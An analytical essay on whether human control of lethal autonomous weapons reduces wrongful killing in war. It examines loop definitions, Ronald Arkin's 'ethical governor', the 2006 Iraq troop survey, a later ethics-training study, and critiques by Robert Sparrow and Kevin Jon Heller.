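# Human control of lethal autonomous weapons: does it reduce harm in war?

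## What human control means and what is in dispute

Lethal autonomous weapons can find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Armed forces have had them since at least the early 1990s. For more than a decade, governments, lawyers, engineers and campaigners have argued over whether a person must be involved in the decision to attack. Supporters of this requirement say human judgment prevents wrongful killing. Opponents say frightened, angry or prejudiced people are the greater danger in war, and the American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that well-built machines could kill fewer civilians. The Turkish broadcaster Anews reported that in November 2026 the member states of the UN convention on conventional weapons put off the question of a binding treaty and gave their expert group two more years.

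The two camps often use the same words for different weapons, and for different jobs that the person might do.

### The weapon and the person's position

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Before activation, people choose the area, the hours and the kind of object to look for, and the UN expert group's draft definition, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons whose operators have set such parameters. Anews notes that the operator may still not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when, or where. A drone that a pilot flies remotely is not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot does the targeting. Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence, since a simple sensor that reacts to a radar signal can be enough.

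Writers on the subject describe the person's position in relation to a "loop", the repeated cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target.

With a person *in the loop*, no attack happens until the person approves it. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target), worked this way. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators largely piloted it themselves and gave up control only for the final dive, when onboard guidance could pursue the chosen target even if the radio link failed.

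With a person *on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while that person watches and can stop it. The American company Anduril, for example, has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out the whole mission while an operator supervises and can step in.

A weapon is *out of the loop* when it attacks with no person able to approve or stop the individual attack. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, detects enemy radar transmitters and destroys them. A newer example is the Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025 as an autonomous loitering munition. It reportedly uses artificial intelligence to pick out and attack targets where jamming has cut its link to an operator.

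These labels describe how a force uses a weapon as much as how engineers built it. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator of an Altius makes the final call to attack or abort, which would put that operator in the loop regardless of how the drone is marketed. A change of settings or orders could move the same drone into another category.

The meaning of "in the loop" is also unclear. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US military uses the term for any weapon that attacks only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Guided missiles that steer themselves to a target after launch therefore count. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered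 to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the commander or the drones selected those targets. Under the stricter meaning, which requires a person to approve each attack before it happens, nobody is in the loop.

### Software that proposes targets

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the attack to people. It might combine drone video, intercepted calls and location data into a list of buildings. An officer then approves an entry and a crew drops an ordinary bomb, so no autonomous weapon is involved. American officials rely on this distinction. A Pentagon official states in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

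The argument about human approval also arises here, because in both arrangements a machine has picked out a person or a building and someone's approval is the last step before the strike. For the people under attack, whether the munition then steers itself matters much less than whether the officer has any reason to approve the attack apart from the software's recommendation. An officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds each has left the choice to the software almost as completely as a crew that launches a Harpy. Just Security adds that AI in the Iran war already performed or advised on steps that come before and after anyone aims a weapon, so rules written for "the weapon" can miss the stage at which a machine influenced the choice.

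### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law limits how war is fought, regardless of the reasons for it. It binds states and people, whatever technology they use. Three of its duties apply to every attack.

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. A gunner who sees an enemy tank and a city bus on the same road may fire only at the tank.

*Proportionality* bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose a lone sniper fires from the roof of a block of flats where forty people are sheltering. The sniper is a lawful target, but bringing down the building to kill him would almost certainly be unlawful.

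*Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and spare civilians. If a commander can watch a suspected arms store for another hour to learn whether a family lives there, and the delay would do little harm to the operation, the commander has to wait.

Image recognition helps most with distinction, the duty to tell military targets from civilians, and only with part of it. Even software that never mistakes a bus for a tank does not determine whether the military advantage of killing one sniper justifies the expected harm to forty residents. Anews reports that the UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments that the law requires.

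The phrase "wrongful killing" is also ambiguous, because the law distinguishes mistaken killings from unlawful ones. A *false positive* is a person or object wrongly classed as a lawful target. It can lead to a civilian's death without any crime, if the attacker took proper care and made a reasonable mistake. An attack can also be unlawful when the target was correctly identified, as in the sniper's case. The number of civilians killed will therefore differ from the number of violations, and a machine could reduce one without reducing the other.

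### Deciding and correcting

People who call for "a human in the loop" may have either of two roles in mind. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what happens if the person does nothing. If the process then produces no result, the person's decision is part of the process; if it continues anyway, the person is there to correct it. An officer who must approve an attack has the first role, and a supervisor with a stop button has the second. Baum and Laux argue that these roles differ in kind, although an older engineering scale of automation treats "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the human has limited time to veto" as neighbouring steps.

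An officer who must approve every attack fails when approval becomes routine and the officer presses the button because the last hundred attacks were fine. No attack can go ahead without this officer, but as Baum and Laux point out, such a person provides no real oversight. An attentive supervisor with a working stop button may protect people better, but fails whenever the machine is too fast or attention drifts. Baum and Laux cite emergency braking in a car, which happens too quickly for anyone to correct, so the driver can influence it only through settings chosen beforehand. Similarly, the crew of an out-of-the-loop weapon can restrict its area and target types before launch but can do nothing about the individual attack.

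Two biases weaken both jobs. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For example, an operator sees the word "hostile" beside a dot on a screen and approves the attack without opening the video. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, and it can occur without a machine. An analyst who is sure that a house is a command post sees a man carry a pipe inside and mistakes it for a rocket launcher. The two biases can also work together. An operator who has accepted the label may open the video and see what the label led him to expect, so that he appears to have checked carefully.

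A second look helps only if it is at least partly independent of the first. Baum and Laux contrast a person who could have reached the same judgment by other means with one whose understanding of the situation comes from the system itself. Their example of the second is a hospital clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has come, over time, from the alarm software she oversees. She can still override the software, but she is poorly placed to notice what it habitually misses. They see a similar problem when one person both runs a process and oversees it. They propose having a separate person review the overall pattern of decisions, and designing systems that alert the operator to disagreement with an independent benchmark.

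Campaigners call for *meaningful human control*, which means that people have enough information, time and power over an attack for the decision to be really theirs. A person can have some of these without the others. For example, an officer who can approve an attack but cannot see the target has power without information, while a supervisor of twenty drones may have plenty of both but no time. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the organisation Article 36, and finds that it still has no universally accepted definition.

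### Three questions

The debate involves three questions: whether humans or machines wrongly kill more people, whether adding a person to a machine reduces those deaths, and whether a person should make the decision to kill even if it does not. Participants often answer one of these questions and claim to have answered another.

Some invented figures show how the comparison between people and machines differs from the effect of combining them.

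| Who chooses and who checks | Targets proposed | Attacks carried out | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Machine alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Machine, with a careful person who refuses 40 wrong and 60 right proposals | 1,000 | 900 | 60 |
| Machine, with a hurried person who refuses 4 wrong proposals | 2,000 | 1,996 | 196 |

In this example the machine makes fewer mistakes than people do, but a careful person still improves on it because the two make different mistakes. Removing the person on the basis of the top two rows would add 40 wrongful attacks. The bottom row shows how adding a person can lead to more wrongful attacks. A person who can only refuse proposals cannot add a wrongful attack to a fixed list, but commanders may feel able to process twice as many targets because someone is checking them. The check would then lower the error rate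 from 10 percent to 9.8, while the number of wrongful attacks nearly doubled. Refusals can also lead to harm, because the 60 lawful targets that the careful person spared may include a rocket crew that goes on to hit a town.

Public statements can easily confuse these matters. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, says that automated functions can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". That may well be true, but it is no reason to remove the person, since a force could use those functions and still require human approval. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons had large humanitarian advantages. The delegate also described human control as important for obeying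 the law, with its form left to each state. If a state can choose any form of control, its support for human control doesn't ensure that a person could prevent a wrongful attack.

Whether a person should make lethal decisions regardless of the death toll is a moral question. Liu and Xu report a principle that humans must have the final say over lethal choices and so bear the moral responsibility for them. Others object that a machine cannot grasp what it means to end a life. Neither view can be refuted by casualty figures or used as evidence that human approval saves lives. Anyone who holds one of these views should say how many additional deaths they would accept to keep the decision in human hands.

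### What incidents can and cannot show

The public lacks the data to compare people and machines by error rate, which would be the natural measure. An error rate is the number of wrong decisions divided by the number of all decisions, and for weapons in war, little is publicly known about the first number and almost nothing about the second. Ten known wrongful attacks could mean an error rate of one in 20 if there were 200 attacks in total, or one in 20,000 if there were 200,000. Armed forces seldom publish how often an operator or a program classified a target correctly, and often nobody records it.

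The incidents that become public are a skewed sample. A wrongful strike leaves bodies and witnesses, and sometimes leads to an inquiry. When an officer looks again and calls off a strike, the people it would have hit may never learn of it. Collections of incidents therefore understate how much harm human checks prevent. They also understate how often software is right, because correctly classifying a farmer as a civilian leaves no incident to record. Nobody knows which omission is larger.

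Even the basic facts of a known attack can be in doubt. A 2021 UN report on the Libyan civil war described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that pursued convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Just Security warns that defence contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so a brochure is weak evidence of what happened in the field.

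A well-documented incident can still show what the machine displayed, what the person knew, how many seconds there were to act and which available fact would have stopped the attack. A single case can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that a person in the loop will always catch the error. It can also help investigators judge whether dividing the work differently between person and machine would have saved lives that day, though they have hindsight that the operator lacked. Experiments are better for measuring how often people catch errors, because researchers who set the task know the right answers and can count both the errors caught and those missed. However, the volunteers in these experiments are not under fire, and their mistakes do not kill anyone.

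## Ronald Arkin's proposal for machines that spare civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, that autonomous weapons could protect civilians. In a 2010 article drawn from the book, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he concedes that no robot will behave perfectly in battle, but claims that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would then die. His laboratory also wrote a program, the "ethical governor", that can stop a robot from firing.

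### Six reasons

Arkin's first argument is that a machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire whenever a target's identity is uncertain. If a soldier at a checkpoint holds fire as a car approaches without slowing down, he may die if the car carries a bomb. A robot in his place could let the car come closer and check again, because its commander can accept losing it.

His second reason is better sensors, such as radar that sees through walls. The third is that designers can leave out fear, anger and frustration, which push soldiers towards crimes. The fourth is that robots need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", a name for confirmation bias under stress, which Arkin believes contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Fifth, before firing, a computer can combine reports from many sensors and intelligence sources much faster than a person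 can. Finally, a robot that works alongside soldiers could watch how everyone behaves and report violations, and its presence alone might deter some.

Only part of Arkin's case supports letting a machine decide to attack. An officer can view the radar image on a screen, and software can merge the intelligence and leave the decision to her. A camera on an unarmed vehicle can record misconduct. A commander can sacrifice a remotely driven robot as readily as an autonomous one. But if a person must approve each attack, it is harder to make decisions free of anger and expectation, or to make them in less time than a person needs to look.

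A machine's settings can also reflect its planners' expectations. In the design from Arkin's laboratory, each mission has its own threshold for how certain the robot must be that it has found an enemy, and planners who expect to meet enemies may set that threshold low. A force that buys a weapon because it fires sooner than the enemy's may also not want it to delay firing to check the target again.

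### The 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from a mental health survey. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the US Army Surgeon General's office set up the survey team at the request of the commanding general in Iraq. The team worked there from 28 August to 3 October 2006, collecting anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and holding interviews and focus groups. It mainly studied the troops' mental health and the care available to them, but Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, notes that it was also the first such team to examine ethical conduct.

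Arkin reports that about 10 percent of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by needlessly damaging Iraqi property or needlessly hitting or kicking someone. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents, and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
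| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. Losing a team member was also associated with more violations. Arkin takes these results as support for building machines without emotions.

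The figures depend on what troops chose to admit. Some may have hidden mistreatment for fear of punishment, despite the promise of anonymity, and respondents had to judge for themselves whether their conduct fit the phrase "when not necessary". The answers about attitudes may instead overstate misconduct, because a soldier who approves of torture on a form may never torture anyone. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops with such thoughts "did not act on them". The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported at the time that 10 percent admitted mistreatment, which is hard to reconcile with the official's claim.

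Published accounts of the survey also disagree. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) write in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* that 44 percent of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, while Arkin's figure implies 55 percent. They also write that 13 percent of soldiers needlessly damaged property and 6 percent needlessly hit or kicked someone. Their numbers make the soldiers look somewhat worse than Arkin's do, so the discrepancy does not weaken his case.

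A larger problem is that the admitted misconduct consisted of blows, insults and broken property. The survey does not measure how often soldiers wrongly killed people, which is the rate an autonomous weapon would have to beat. Much of the mistreatment probably happened when troops searched houses or dealt with crowds, which most autonomous weapons would not do.

The link with anger is also weaker evidence than it seems. Soldiers who see a lot of fighting have more reason to be angry and more contact with civilians, so anger may be only part of the cause of mistreatment. When Warner and colleagues later surveyed one brigade in Iraq, exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of mistreatment. Post-traumatic stress did not predict mistreatment after they controlled for combat exposure, but they did not measure anger separately.

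Arkin also cites S.L.A. Marshall, an American military historian who wrote in 1947 that only 15 percent of 400 men interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 percent had the opportunity. Historians dispute this figure and doubt that Marshall gathered his data systematically. Even if the figure were right, it would add little to the case for machines that spare civilians, because a soldier who does not shoot does not endanger bystanders.

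### How the ethical governor works

The governor sits between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the parts that carry out its actions. When the software proposes an attack, the governor can let it through, change it or block it. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

Before the mission, people authorise the use of lethal force and someone accepts responsibility for it. They also load two sets of rules. Prohibitions drawn from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, stay in a permanent store that nobody can change without two-key permission. Rules for the mission go into a temporary store and include further prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside a marked "kill zone", and obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys.

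For each proposed attack the governor then goes through these steps:

1. It turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into simple statements, for example "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". If the robot is not certain enough about the target's identity, it may not fire, though it can try to get a better look.
2. It compares the statements with every active prohibition. A single match blocks the attack, and the governor reports the reason to the robot's planning software and the operator.
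3. It looks for an obligation to attack. If there is none, the robot holds fire even though no rule forbids the attack.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians and buildings from different weapons and release points, and compares this with the importance of the target.
5. If it finds an acceptable combination, it lets the robot fire in that way. Otherwise it blocks the attack.

The machine may fire only if no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the expected harm stays within a limit. The limit depends on the target's "military necessity" score, from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a score of 1 allowed no collateral damage, 2 allowed low damage, 3 and 4 allowed medium, and 5 allowed high. Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical.

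A person judges how much destroying a target would help to win a battle and gives the governor that judgment as a number. That person still makes the most difficult part of the proportionality judgment, but earlier and with less information. If a ceasefire begins while the robot is in the air, or the convoy turns out to be carrying wounded men home, someone has to correct the number or withdraw the authorisation.

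### A convoy near a hospital

Arkin's team tested the governor in a computer simulation of a drone sent to find and attack enemy forces. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside the kill zone and the control software orders an attack, but the governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocks the attack.

The other scenario also tests how the governor weighs harm. The drone finds an enemy convoy in a kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and the mission rules oblige the drone to attack enemy convoys. The convoy's necessity score is 2, so the governor may accept only low collateral damage.

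The governor starts with the most effective weapon on board, a 500-pound GBU-12 bomb. It rejects release points from which the blast would damage the hospital, because the law forbids that, or the apartment building, because too many people live there. It then finds a release point that spares both buildings. The people in the taxi may die, but the governor treats this as acceptable and lets the drone drop the bomb.

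A careful officer might have chosen differently. The program tries the most effective weapon first and moves to a weaker one only if it finds no acceptable release point, so it can choose a bomb without checking whether a smaller weapon would do less harm. The drone also carried four Hellfire missiles. In the team's illustrative figures, the bomb had a 90 percent chance of success against a small convoy and a Hellfire had 20 percent, but the bomb endangered civilians within 2,000 feet and the missile only within 20 feet. If each missile's chance was independent, all four together would have had about a 59 percent chance of success. The duty to take precautions raises questions such as whether that chance was high enough to justify sparing the taxi, which this version of the governor does not evaluate.

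The drone, the weapons' effects and the people on the ground were all simulated. More importantly, each scenario began after the drone had correctly identified the enemy. The tests therefore showed that software can apply written rules to correct facts, but they did not examine whether a camera could tell the convoy from a line of delivery trucks. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of the research.

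The team called the governor a "second opinion" on the decision to fire, but its value is limited because it relies on the robot's perceptual system to identify the target. If that system mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the governor will assess the attack as one on a troop carrier and may approve it. The design allowed for outside intelligence that might expose such a mistake, but the team had not yet decided how the governor would weigh that intelligence.

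### Robert Sparrow's objections

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) points out in *Robots and respect* that a robot hunting armed men must distinguish an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. It must also recognise and count unarmed people nearby to estimate the harm to them. Image recognition has improved greatly since he wrote, which weakens this objection.

Sparrow's examples about context are less dated. In many countries men carry guns as a matter of honour, so a rifle does not prove that its owner is fighting. A tank may be standing in a playground for children to climb on. A wounded, unconscious soldier is no longer a lawful target, but from the air he may look like a soldier lying in ambush. A sharper image may not help, because the answer depends on what has happened and what people intend. People get these cases wrong too, and Sparrow claims only that they can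 often work them out from the context and how people usually behave.

Sparrow also objects to treating ethics as a list of clear rules. He argues that telling murder from lawful killing requires an understanding of intention, rights and justice that no list of rules can supply. This objection matters for the claim that a robot could take over the whole decision, but it matters less if the governor only has to prevent some wrongful attacks. For example, a lock that stops a weapon from firing at a hospital can save patients even if it can't tell murder from lawful killing.

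Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* argues that the governor would have saved lives in October 2015, when American forces attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. According to the essay, a drone with Arkin's software would not have fired on its own, because its rules would normally include the coordinates of hospitals and its cameras could recognise a red cross or red crescent on a roof. This is plausible if someone had loaded the correct coordinates or the cameras could see an emblem. But the governor could also warn or stop a human crew, so the example supports using it without supporting the crew's removal. The essay also accepts that nobody can write a rule for every situation and suggests adding machines that learn moral habits from examples. Arkin has opposed this because operators could not reliably predict what such a machine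 would do or reconstruct why it did it.

One possible remedy is for the machine to refer difficult cases to a person. Sparrow replies that recognising a moral difficulty takes the same judgment as resolving it, so a machine that can't be trusted to resolve such cases can't be trusted to recognise them. That seems too strong, because a program can estimate its confidence that an object is a tank, and refer the case when confidence is low, without any moral judgment. It would still fail to refer cases where it was confident and wrong, which may be the most dangerous.

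Arkin and Sparrow also disagree about the standard a machine should meet. Arkin asks whether it would do better than soldiers. Sparrow argues that when innocent lives are at stake the standard may have to be perfection, even if people seldom reach it. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, he cannot excuse himself by saying others usually kill three. This is a good point about individual guilt, but a commander who must choose between two ways of carrying out an attack cannot choose perfection. If one would kill two civilians and the other three, choosing the first would save a life. Sparrow recognises that Arkin's argument works for someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths, but objects that this is a controversial way to judge conduct in war.

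Sparrow also concedes an important part of Arkin's case. Submarines, military aircraft, tanks and air defences are much easier to recognise than insurgents in a town, and few civilians may be near them. Machines might identify such targets more reliably than people do, and he says the claim that they never could "simply looks false". He still supports a ban on grounds of respect for the enemy, which do not depend on error rates.

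### Soldiers with better tools

Both men mostly compare an autonomous robot with a soldier on the battlefield, but a more realistic alternative to the autonomous robot is often one that a soldier controls from a distance. That soldier is in no danger himself, so he can also risk the machine to avoid shooting a civilian.

But distance does not prevent wrongful killing. Arkin cites news reports from 2010 that blamed drone operators for civilian deaths in Afghanistan, and he worries that people who kill from far away may stop thinking of their victims as human. Dakota Digital Academy disputes this, because drone operators often watch a target and his family for hours and get to know them better than an artillery officer would. If the reports were right, something other than fear for their own lives caused those crews' mistakes. This weakens Arkin's argument from self-preservation but is consistent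 with his arguments about expectations and overload.

Remote control also needs a working radio link. Where jamming cuts the link, a force may have to choose between an autonomous weapon, a soldier on the spot and no attack at all. Sparrow similarly argues against human supervision on the grounds that a weapon that must radio for approval loses much of its military advantage, which lies in its speed and its ability to work without communications. Arkin's case is therefore strongest where the weapon cannot contact an operator and the targets are easy to recognise.

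Elsewhere a force could give the soldier a governor. Arkin (2015) welcomes research on "ethical advisory systems" that would help soldiers to decide. A stronger version would let either the person or the program block an attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that a gunner would wrongly fire at 10 out of every 100 civilians he is unsure about, and that a governor misses 10 percent of such mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, only one civilian in 100 comes under fire. If both rely on the same blurred video, the governor may miss all ten mistakes. A second check can therefore be much less effective when it is not independent of the first.

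### Training instead of replacing soldiers

Arkin thinks it unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horrors of battle, even with training. But his own evidence suggests that the training and leadership were poor. In one survey, a third of Marines and over a quarter of soldiers did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made clear that they should not mistreat noncombatants. A second survey in 2007 found similar levels of misconduct, before any systematic ethics training had begun.

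Warner and colleagues assessed a programme that an American general in Iraq ordered in response. Between December 2007 and January 2008, about 3,500 soldiers in one brigade attended sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, seven or eight months into a 15-month deployment. They watched short scenes from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed them with their own leaders, who used a script about looting, killing noncombatants and reporting crimes. Senior leaders first taught the leaders below them, who then taught their own subordinates.

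The researchers compared anonymous answers that 397 soldiers of the brigade gave before the training with those that 421 soldiers gave about three months after it.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had needlessly damaged or destroyed private property | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Had needlessly hit or kicked a noncombatant | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Had seen a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
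| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

The fall in hitting and kicking was too small to rule out chance. The other changes in the table were statistically significant.

The study had no untrained comparison group, and because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers could not follow individual soldiers. Soldiers also heard the earlier survey results and their leaders' expectations in the script, so some may simply have learned which answers looked good. Warner and colleagues consider this unlikely because they protected anonymity and waited three months. They also note that the soldiers surveyed after the training had seen more of several kinds of combat, which would normally predict worse behaviour.

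The results make it harder to treat the 2006 figures as the best that human soldiers can do. A short training session may have cut needless destruction by more than half. But over a third of the trained soldiers still did not say they would report a comrade who had killed an innocent person, and the study did not measure wrongful shootings. When Arkin defended his proposal again in 2015, he cited the 2006 survey as a reason for pessimism about reforming soldiers and did not mention the training study.

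### Arkin's conditions and the fate of the governor

Arkin has proposed using such robots only in some kinds of war. In *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, an IEEE Spectrum guest post based partly on a 2013 article, he wrote that the technology would take considerable time and was not a short-term goal for current conflicts, which were typically counterinsurgencies. In 2015 he called for narrow missions, such as guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone, fighting snipers or clearing rooms. He wanted the robots used alongside soldiers in high-intensity wars between states, where they would encounter fewer civilians, and he wanted people to be able to override them during an attack.

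These conditions make the proposal safer but its main evidence less relevant. The troops in the 2006 survey were fighting a counterinsurgency, the kind of war from which Arkin would exclude the robots. Judging whether the robots would save lives in a war between states would require knowing how often soldiers wrongly kill civilians in such wars. Room clearing also fits poorly with the aim of avoiding civilians, since families may be hiding in the rooms.

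Arkin answers calls for a ban by comparing autonomous weapons with precision-guided bombs. He says Human Rights Watch regarded the use of such bombs in towns as a moral imperative, and argues that a robot that spared more civilians than soldiers do would deserve the same support. The comparison is incomplete because people have already chosen the target of a guided bomb.

Arkin supports a moratorium on developing and deploying the machines until researchers can show that the machines would protect noncombatants better than soldiers do, and he would accept a ban if that proves impossible. He also wants research to continue, so his moratorium could not cover all development, and states would have to agree on where research ends and prohibited development begins. In the IEEE Spectrum post, he doubted that a moratorium was likely.

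The US Army Research Office funded the prototype, but what happened to it afterward is unclear. Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that after handing in such a project "you get little or no feedback", although the Defense Department kept talking to him. In an interview with Weng for the website Robohub, he said his group had developed an "intervening" version of the governor for health care. No armed force has publicly confirmed fitting the governor to a weapon, and no published trial appears to have compared a weapon fitted with it to soldiers facing the same targets.

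## The case for a human decision and Kevin Jon Heller's reply

Two documents did much to shape the case for keeping a person in the decision to kill: Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) and a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. Heyns agreed with part of Arkin's case. He wrote that robots would typically not act out of revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear, and that states might have a duty to use them if they could obey the law better than people do. But he thought decisions in war may require common sense, compassion and a grasp of other people's intentions, which people at least might have and robots do not.

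Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, replies to such arguments at length in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He claims that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, keeps fear and anger out of his decisions and does what he has decided to do. He says decades of psychological research indicate that no such soldier exists. He expects that autonomous weapons will eventually obey international humanitarian law better than real soldiers, but he does not claim that they already do.

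### A mother, two children and toy guns

Human Rights Watch argued that telling civilians from fighters often depends on reading intentions, and that only a being with emotions can read them. Its example is a frightened mother who runs after her two children and yells at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but an autonomous weapon might register only a person running towards it and two armed individuals.

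Heller replies that the law mostly depends on visible conduct. A soldier in enemy uniform is a lawful target even when asleep. Soldiers surrender by raising their hands or waving a white flag, and one who hopes to surrender but gives no sign remains a target. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and acts such as firing at troops or carrying ammunition to the front line count as taking part whatever the person is thinking. A machine has to recognise clothes, objects and gestures in these cases.

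This is a good answer for a war between uniformed armies, and Human Rights Watch had already accepted that uniforms make the problem easier. It is weaker where fighters dress as civilians. Sparrow has also argued that signs of surrender vary between countries and kinds of unit, so an observer may have to interpret an unfamiliar gesture.

Heller divides the toy-gun example into three versions. In the easiest, the guns look like toys, so the task is to recognise an object. If the guns look real, the mother's words may still show that the children are playing, and software could translate them when a foreign soldier could not. But if she shouts nothing as clear as "toy" or "play", Heller accepts that a soldier would be better than an autonomous weapon at seeing that she fears a terrible misunderstanding and that the children are playing.

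For the easiest version, he cites PatScan, a commercial weapon detector that recognises some types of gun with nearly 95 percent certainty, and a Chinese company's software that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, with 94.78 percent accuracy. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic trace the gun figure to a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels, and the clothing figure to the company's own material. Newer software may well do better, but accuracy in a shopping mall is weak evidence of accuracy in a smoke-filled street where people are trying to deceive the camera.

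Even a reliable score of 95 percent could be dangerous. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of armed people and 95 percent of unarmed people, and 20 of the 1,000 people in a village carry guns. The detector flags 19 of the armed people and 49 of the unarmed ones, so nearly three-quarters of those it flags are false positives. A soldier with the same error rates would produce the same proportion of false positives. Determining which would kill fewer villagers requires knowing how often each mistakes an unarmed person for an armed one.

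### The soldier who has not slept

Heller then makes the example more realistic by describing the soldier as a new recruit who has been awake for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and recently saw a close friend killed. Fighting is going on around him, and the boys with the realistic toy guns are fifteen. To hold his fire, the soldier has to see fear rather than anger in the mother's face, recognise that the boys are playing, conclude that nobody is attacking him and lower his weapon before he shoots in self-defence. Heller argues that people may be capable of all this and still fail to do it.

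His best-known evidence is a series of experiments that Joshua Correll and colleagues published in 2002. Participants saw brief images of Black and white men who held either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone, a can or a wallet, and had to decide as fast as possible whether to shoot. They mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. Participants needed less certainty that a Black man was armed before they fired, although the man's race did not affect how well they could tell a gun from a harmless object.

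Heller describes the participants as police officers, but the 2002 experiments tested students and members of the public. In a 2007 study, Correll's group compared police officers with members of the public. The officers also reacted faster to armed Black men than to armed white men, but they did not require less certainty before shooting a Black man. Trained people thus seemed to avoid the mistake that Heller uses as his example, at least in the laboratory.

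A study by Kevin Fleming and colleagues (2010) is closer to war because it tested American military cadets. The researchers showed them the face of a white, Black or Middle Eastern man, then briefly showed them a man in civilian clothes holding either a gun or a common object such as a drill. The cadets had to decide quickly whether to shoot. They wrongly chose to shoot unarmed men more often after seeing a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress. In a village where most men wear robes, a soldier with this bias would be quicker to fire at most of them.

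Other studies that Heller cites examine what weapons, fear and exhaustion do to people:

| Who took part | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Students identifying objects in pictures of men | Whether the student held a gun or a ball | Those who held a gun were more likely to see guns |
| Police officers facing suspects who were armed or surrendering | How anxious the officers were | Wrong decisions nearly doubled under high anxiety, to almost 20 percent |
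| Norwegian cadets in extreme need of sleep | An order to fire at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants | 59 percent were willing to obey |

Together these studies make it hard to believe in the idealised soldier, but they do not compare soldiers with machines. The Norwegian result does not favour machines, because a weapon carries out such an order every time unless someone has programmed it to refuse. Many of the mistakes came from having to answer within moments, and operating an armed robot remotely can ease that pressure.

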